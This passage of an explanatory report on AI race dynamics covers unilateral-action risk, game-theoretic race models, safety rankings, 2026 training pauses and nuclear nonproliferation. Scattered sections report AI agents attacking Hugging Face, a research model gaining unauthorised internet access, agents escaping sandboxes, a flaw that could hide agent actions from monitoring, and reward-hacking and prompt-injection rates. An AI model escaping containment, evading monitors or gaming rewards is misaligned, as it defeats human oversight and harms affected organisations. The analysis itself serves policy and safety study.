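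The simplest way to reduce this risk is for developers to share information and discuss it. But they may still disagree, and the information itself is sometimes dangerous. Developers who can't talk to each other could instead demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how strong it should be when steps are equally likely to be good or bad and their values vary about as much as people's errors. If two people could each take the step, each should act only if they estimate its value to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. For a step whose true value is −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of the four acts from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, that chance is still 94% under the higher threshold.

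They could also agree to follow a single decision, even if some of them disagree with it. Letting one person decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, would reduce the chance of the mistake among five people from 58% to 16%, because only that person's error would count. A majority vote would reduce it to 3%, since at least three people would have to make the same mistake. Existing laws can have a similar effect within a country. Between countries, the problem remains, because the country with the most favourable view of a step will be the most likely to allow it.

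But dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to require Galileo to have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call embarrassing for their argument. They reply that people may remember successful dissent better than failed dissent. Scholars in Galileo's time may also have deferred to authority far too much, in which case it would have helped if some had acted independently more than the principle allows. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so they may need less encouragement to act alone.

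This reply is fairly convincing when applied to publishing a dangerous model, because a developer cannot withdraw released weights the way Galileo could have withdrawn his claims. It is weaker for whistle-blowing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, but most people with access to them would probably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might have to include people outside the group able to act.

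With AI, too, a vote among the companies able to build a dangerous system would leave out people who never acquired the means because they considered it too dangerous to build. It would also leave out nearly everyone a failure might harm. And closer cooperation among a few powerful companies could help them pursue their own interests, another danger that Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often prevent the harm. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug doesn't need to withhold it over possible side effects, because later trials will test for them. Markets even benefit from overly optimistic entrepreneurs, because most failures do little harm to other people and a few successes help everyone. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly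 regulated activities and new technologies, and he expected future AI to fit all three descriptions.

Regulation has developed since then, but it is far from the series of trials a new drug must pass. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three serious proposals before the US Congress that would give the government the power to block dangerous models. Even if Congress passed one, it would not bind a developer in another country who altered a model that was already public.

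Another objection is that sensible people would allow for the curse on their own. A developer's choice to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others probably thought publishing was a bad idea, which is evidence that the developer has misjudged it. So a rational developer should be more cautious than its own estimate suggests. But it shouldn't always hold back, because if every developer did that, none of them could infer what the others thought from their silence.

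One compromise from game theory is for each developer who favours a step, such as publishing, to take it only some of the time. Suppose 15 developers each judge correctly 75% of the time, and good and bad steps are equally likely and equally important. If they all follow their own judgement, then when a step is bad, at least one of them will take it 99% of the time. If they correctly account for the chance that others will act, each should act on a favourable judgement only about 15% of the time. As a group, they would then take about 43% of the bad steps and miss about 18% of the good ones. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

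So rational caution greatly reduces the curse without removing it. It requires developers to know roughly how many others face the same choice and how reliable their judgement is. Unlike a company bidding in an auction, a developer considering an unprecedented model has no past cases to learn from. An overconfident developer is also the least likely to take others' inaction as a warning, and one that cares only about profit has no reason to make the calculation.

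### How much developers differ today

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One test measures how often a model reward hacks. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

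This test is the most relevant to accidents, because reward hacking contributed to the attacks in 2026 and was also the trading firm's problem. The worst rate is nearly 80 times the best. But most cheating in a test is harmless, and 25 scenarios cover only a few kinds of work, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the worst model is 80 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the best.

Developers rank differently on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, and attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time. Their success rate was 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. One Google model came first on this test, while another did very badly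 on the other test. Which developer is least careful therefore depends partly on which precaution one measures. Gray Swan developed 12 of its new tests with Nvidia, although it says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. They graded each company in six areas, including how it assesses risks and "existential safety", the index's term for how a company plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can no longer control.

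| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

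The companies differ a lot overall, but much less in existential safety, where even the best grade is D+. The reviewers called the companies' attempts in this area "entirely inadequate". If the reviewers are right, the weakest-link picture of nine careful developers and one careless one is too optimistic, because no developer is yet careful enough to set the standard.

Companies score higher on the index if they publish policies, cooperate with outside testers and answer questions. Companies that do these things probably build safer systems, but a secretive company could be more careful than its grade suggests, and a company with excellent policies could ignore them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, complained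 that companies had retreated from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

OpenAI had the second-best grade in the index in July 2026, the month its agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of those agents ran on an unreleased research model, which a comparison of commercial products would not have included. The index also used only evidence collected by June 3.

Both comparisons cover well-known developers that bad publicity could hurt. The least careful developer may be a firm of a dozen people that alters a downloaded model and never publishes a safety policy or submits its model for outside testing. For such a firm, Gray Swan's results for open-weight models are useful mainly as a measure of the model before the firm alters it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that people who run an open-weight model themselves want to know that it is reasonably aligned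 by default. Even if it is, the firm's own training could make it less aligned.

### When the least careful developer matters less

A careless developer's risk depends on more than carelessness. For any developer, the risk is roughly

p = c × m × u

where c is the chance that it gets a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, m is the chance that such a system is dangerously misaligned, and u is the chance that nobody stops it in time. In the earlier example, suppose that every developer has a powerful enough system, so that c is 1, and that others stop half of all failures, so that u is 50%. The careless developer's 20% risk then corresponds to an m of 40%, and a careful developer's 1% risk to an m of 2%.

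If a careless developer cannot get a powerful enough system, c is zero and its carelessness is harmless to the rest of the world. Most careless developers are in this position today. They stay in it as long as dangerous systems are too expensive for them to train, the owners of those systems keep the weights secure, and distillation passes on too little of the systems' ability. But open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, so this protection may not last long for any particular level of ability. It would last much longer if costs levelled off before small developers could afford them, as work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests they might.

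A leading developer might also use its own system to stop a weaker one that goes wrong. In that case u is small for the careless developer but not for the leader, because nobody has a system stronger than the leader's. Suppose that others stop 95% of the careless developer's failures but only 10% of the leader's. The careless developer's risk is then 40% × 5% = 2%, and the leader's is 2% × 90% = 1.8%. The two developers add almost equally to the overall risk, even though the careless one is 20 times as likely to build a misaligned system.

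For this to work, the leader needs a large lead, systems it can trust, and enough time to help everyone else prepare. Recent events in cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages, show how a lead can help. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI #197*, thezvi remarked that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. The agency's warning gives defenders a head start, but they still have to replace the old cryptography before other developers catch up.

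Containment fails if nobody notices the problem or knows where it comes from. OpenAI had its agents' records on its own computers, but it still took a week after their attack on Hugging Face ended to connect the attack to them. A defender trying to trace a small firm's system would have no such records. Some harms are also much easier to cause than to stop, and a stronger model may be little help against them. So a leader can contain later failures when they develop slowly, defence is easier than attack, and the weaker system cannot do irreversible damage before someone responds.

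The most capable developer may even be the main danger. *AI Safety* (2024) argues for this kind of worry with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip and lets her climb higher, which makes the fall worse. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, a precaution that only delays the failure will make it worse. A careful developer could avoid every small accident and keep going until it built a system whose first failure was catastrophic.

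This conclusion depends on the failure being certain. A precaution that only delays failure still helps if developers use the extra time to guard against it, and precautions that teach developers how to align stronger systems are closer to a safeguard than a delay. Still, the leader is usually the first to learn whether its methods work at a new level of ability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that some safety techniques may work only up to a certain level of ability, or may fail when ability jumps suddenly. Companies that follow can study the leader's mistakes if the leader survives them and tells others.

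The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this worry, since the best-documented attacks on real organisations came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades in the index. Their models were unusually capable, and the companies were running demanding hacking tests on a large scale. But they also kept detailed records, searched them and published what they found. A careless company might have had similar incidents without knowing it, so a count of known incidents tends to make careful companies look worse.

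The leader is most likely to be the main danger if alignment is difficult for everyone, if systems improve in sudden jumps, or if no one can contain the first failure. If the leader builds powerful AI safely and its methods work, the danger shifts towards developers who later gain the same ability but don't use those methods. The leader can therefore go from being the greatest risk to being the best available protection within a year. A careless developer that was once too weak to matter can become the greatest risk as its systems improve, even if it is no more careless than before.

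## How competition pushes careful developers to take more risk

Even careful developers may cut back on safety when a rival is close behind, and several researchers have built mathematical models of such races. The models are too simple to predict what a particular company will do, but they help explain when a developer gains by being less careful. The behavior of AI companies in 2026 only partly fits these models.

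### When only the winner's precautions count

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The race ends before the other teams finish, so only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

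A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by skimping on safety.

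Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount k raises its chance of winning by k/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of k in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

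s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, everyone takes full precautions. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium because no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
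|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge about capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can expect to lose almost certainly if it takes full precautions. When every team's capability is known to all, close races are the dangerous ones. The leading team cuts its safety until the second team no longer gains by trying to overtake it, so the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is 1 ahead takes full precautions.

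AI companies are fairly close to this last case, since public tests reveal within days who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could sometimes keep their progress private, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Their result concerns only knowledge of who is ahead, so it gives no reason to hide accidents, which other developers could learn from.

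### When anyone's recklessness can end the race

A losing developer's system could also cause a catastrophe. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts with the American project that built the first atomic bomb. In 1942 some of its physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking that chance. But he let the work continue after a calculation put the risk at slightly under three in a million, a figure whose precision Polborn calls pure fantasy.

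In Polborn's model, each of N developers chooses x, how freely its technology may operate. A looser setting makes the technology stronger. At some unknown level it also causes a catastrophe for everyone, and F(x) is the chance of this if the loosest setting anyone has chosen is x. So the catastrophe depends on the least careful developer, as in a weakest-link problem. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins with probability

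x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)

where α measures how much a stronger technology improves the odds. With α near 0, everyone has about the same chance of winning. With a very high α, the strongest nearly always wins. A developer gets −1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 if it loses and π if it wins. For example, π = 0.1 means that it values winning a tenth as much as it fears catastrophe. Compton's first reaction corresponds to π = 0.

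A developer that is stricter than another can loosen its restrictions to match without adding any risk, because the risk already depends on the less strict one. Doing so improves its own chance of winning. So in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each developer settles on a single level, they all choose the same level. The developer with the highest π has the most to gain from loosening further, so its incentives alone determine which levels can last. In the earlier example, nine developers stayed careful although one was careless, but in Polborn's model the nine would loosen their restrictions too.

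A shared level x* below the maximum can last only if

((N − 1)/N²) × (π/(1 + π/N)) × α ≤ ε(x*)

where π belongs to the most reckless developer. The left side measures that developer's temptation to loosen its restrictions slightly. On the right is the survival elasticity, ε(x*) = x* × F′(x*)/(1 − F(x*)), where F′ is the rate at which the risk rises with x. It gives the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the loosest developer raises x by 1%. If that chance falls from 60% to 58.8%, it has fallen by 2% of its former value, so ε is 2.

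With π = 0.1 and α = 10, the left side is 0.24 for two developers and 0.16 for five. Two developers will hold back only if loosening by another 1% would lower the chance of survival by at least 0.24%. Even then, a developer might gain from a large step when a small one would bring no gain. If risk rises in proportion to x and developers can take steps of any size, the chance of catastrophe is at least 19% with two developers and about 16% with five. A developer with no competitors would have no reason to take any risk.

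The outcome depends heavily on α. With two developers and π still at 0.1, the safest equilibrium carries a 7% risk when α is 3 and a 42% risk when α is 30. If α is high enough, every developer abandons all restraint, even if they all fear catastrophe far more than they value winning. Total recklessness is also an equilibrium at every value of α, because a developer that tightened its restrictions alone would lose ground without making anyone safer. Polborn mostly discusses the safest equilibrium and cites Hirshleifer's argument that people would naturally settle on it, though rivals who distrust one another might not.

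### Whether more competitors make it worse

In Polborn's model, two is the worst number of competitors, provided π is no more than 1. A slightly stronger system improves a developer's odds of winning considerably against one rival, but less against four. The developer's own loss in a catastrophe is the same however many competitors there are, so as their number grows, the temptation to take more risk shrinks faster than the deterrent.

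In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the danger, because a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. One of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so its carelessness seldom hurts it. When nobody knows any team's capability, cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as in a two-team race. Adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

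Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that quit would still suffer if a rival's AGI caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

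In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can also reduce the risk if there are few firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that such firms can spend some of the extra money on safety. So to tell whether a merger or a new entrant would make the race safer, a government would need to know the number of competitors, whether a loser's system can cause a catastrophe, and what firms do with the money they save.

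### Laggards

One competitor is usually ahead of the other. In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by chance. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that is far behind is unlikely to win even if it takes more risk, so it waits. A state that is behind also waits if the two are only moderately hostile. For instance, the United Kingdom would probably not compromise on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon.

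A trailing developer is dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and only slightly behind. It can win by cutting corners on safety but probably not otherwise, and doing so may push the leader to take more risk too. Helping such a developer catch up would make everyone safer, but helping a weaker or friendlier one would make the race more dangerous. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind the American leaders could be either kind, depending on how much it and its government would mind losing.

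Stafford and colleagues also found that making a powerful version of a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because a state that would have chosen a weaker version may now deploy the powerful one. Past a certain point, further improvements always reduce the risk. Hostile rivals reach that point sooner, because they were already willing to deploy dangerous versions.

### The "suicide region"

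A large enough catastrophe might seem certain to deter everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which dates from December 2025 in its first version, argues that it might not. Two players are each ready to deploy AGI. Let V be its value to whoever deploys first, q the chance that it is aligned, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the expected results are

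Leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D

Both players face the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever qV exceeds I, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if qV exceeds I + (1 − q)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

Suppose that I is 10, q is 80% and D is 100. Leading is better than following if V is above 12.5, but it is worthwhile in itself only if V is above 37.5. Between these values is the suicide region, where each developer prefers to go first although both would be better off if neither deployed. At V = 20, for example, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. If D rises to 1,000, the suicide region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

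This assumes that the other player will deploy anyway. If a player at V = 20 thought its rival was more than 30% likely to never deploy either, it would do better to wait. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that players could cooperate if the harm from misalignment exceeded the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race starts, and that once the race is under way, each side expects the other to accelerate.

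Winning the race may also be worth less than developers believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage and that cooperation serves everyone's interests better. In the example above, if the follower kept a quarter of the value, it would expect −16 and the leader −18, so neither would want to go first.

The problem gets worse when a developer believes it is safer than its rivals. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 60%, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm (D = 100), then it sees an extra benefit of 20 from going first. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the larger this benefit becomes. Tan finds such reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who cannot all be right that their own company is the safest.

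### People and language models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

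The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 it could earn in a round. But a winner that had played Unsafe could lose all its earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, a winner that had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

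The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. In an even race, a player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

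The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. Unsafe players also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment did not test the shared catastrophe that matters most in Polborn and Tan's models.

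In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with language models as players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

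The models used different strategies. An opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the researchers told it that it was playing an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

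It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They call their findings exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they used. Their study therefore does little to confirm the result from human players, and neither study provides much evidence about how a company's board would act.

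### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their precautions depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. The company might lower its safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious danger, because doing so would then add little to the total risk.

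In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like the close race described by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic is at least being candid, since a company that promised to pause whatever its rivals did might break that promise in a close race. But rivals can now see that by catching up they can remove one of Anthropic's reasons to stop.

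These clauses rely on a marginal-risk argument, which compares a new system with what is already available instead of with a world without such systems. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released gpt-oss. The argument is fairly strong for misuse, because a criminal who can already download a capable model gains little from a second one of the same quality.

The argument that one more system adds little risk when others already exist is weaker for accidents, because a second misaligned system can fail independently of the first. If existing systems carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a new one has an independent risk of 1%, the new one adds 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point if it were the only system. It would add almost no risk only if it would fail in the same circumstances as the existing systems.

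Small increases in risk can also add up when each developer compares itself with the last. If every developer considers it acceptable to release a system 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, ten such releases raise the risk per system from 1% to 2.6%. A clause that requires a company to remain safer than its rivals slows this down, but it still lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest.

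### The pauses of 2026

Companies also slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI's new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

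OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that their earlier review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

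Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's delay is more surprising because the company says no incident caused it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the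 lost time.

In the most pessimistic versions of the models, no developer would do any of this alone. One likely reason for the difference in practice is that some of the harm fell on one company in particular. The break-in at Hugging Face lost OpenAI money and damaged its reputation, whereas the harm from a catastrophe cancels out in Tan's calculation because everyone bears it. A company has a commercial reason to prevent another such incident whatever its rivals do, but that reason would not necessarily stop it from taking a step with a small chance of destroying everyone, itself included.

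The pauses were also short, lasting two weeks, 11 days and at least six weeks. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier, so the leading companies could stop briefly without being overtaken by developers of open models, though they risked falling behind each other. Employees also had some influence, which the models of competition leave out because they treat each company as one decision-maker. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

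### Calls for a common limit

The companies' leaders have said that pauses by individual companies are not enough. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

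The companies found it easier to agree in public than to slow down together. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump are obstacles to a joint effort. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI postponed its plans, while Anthropic listed in November and raised $81.3 billion, 11 days before it announced its delay.

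On September 29 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It had no legal force, but in early December the signatories agreed on some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. These commitments cover how companies supervise their models and do not set a common pace of development.

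In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei called for a law. His proposals included a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before it crossed the next threshold. Congress had passed none of the bills before it.

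Such appeals fit the models well. A developer that would lose by slowing down alone may gain if everyone slows down, so it can sincerely want a rule and still race without one. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for regulation therefore need not be purely public-spirited. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave a harsher explanation, "regulatory capture", in which large companies seek rules they can afford to follow and small ones cannot. A wish to burden competitors could explain the essays, but it is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic delayed its own model before any rule required a delay.

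In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too, because they can keep up at a lower speed. Anthropic's delay is a partial test of this. OpenAI responded that day by proposing future limits, and it is too early to know whether other companies will train more slowly as a result.

Sacks also objected that Amodei's rules would not suit the many small, customised models that businesses now use. Safety advocates reply that these models also carry risks. A pause by the leading developers does not stop anyone from altering a model that is already public, though it does delay the release of stronger ones. If other developers keep working, a careful company that pauses for six weeks may lose six weeks of its lead.

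## What the control of nuclear technology teaches

A company that slows down alone cannot stop others from going ahead. Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons since 1945, when only the United States had them. Nine countries are thought to have them today, many fewer than American leaders feared in the early 1960s. People who want to limit the spread of powerful AI often cite this record, while others think the two technologies are too different for the comparison to help much.

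### A scarce material

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These are fissile materials, which can sustain the very fast chain reaction that causes the explosion. In natural uranium, only about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the useful kind. Most power reactors need fuel with about 4% uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. From those 1,000 atoms, an enrichment plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 to make reactor fuel, and nearly all of them to make bomb material. A country that makes reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactors, but extracting it requires processing intensely radioactive used fuel.

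Governments control nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the plutonium and highly enriched uranium needed to make them. Reactors are large, expensive and hard to hide, although a small enrichment plant can fit into an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors can count the material in plants they know about. Countries that make nuclear equipment can refuse to sell it to buyers that reject inspections, and can offer help with nuclear power to those that accept them. Powerful countries can also reduce demand for nuclear weapons by promising to defend allies that might otherwise want their own.

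### A design without the material

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how far a country could get toward building one without secret information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates (National Security Archive, 2025). A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to rely on published sources. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away a secret.

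The physicists chose a plutonium bomb, which was harder to design than a uranium one but more efficient. After about three years they had plans detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The material would have cost far more than the design. The experiment's report estimated that making 50 kilograms of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million. Running them would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year.

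The experiment does not show that anyone could design a bomb from public information. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since the three chosen were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment*, Wellerstein (2012) doubted the result, though he called his doubts a hunch. He added that a paper design is still far from a bomb, which requires producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without a fatal accident. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, and so do large AI training runs.

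### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 an American government committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country could legally have its own enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to work out what such a plant was for. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations. He added penalties for violators, which no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

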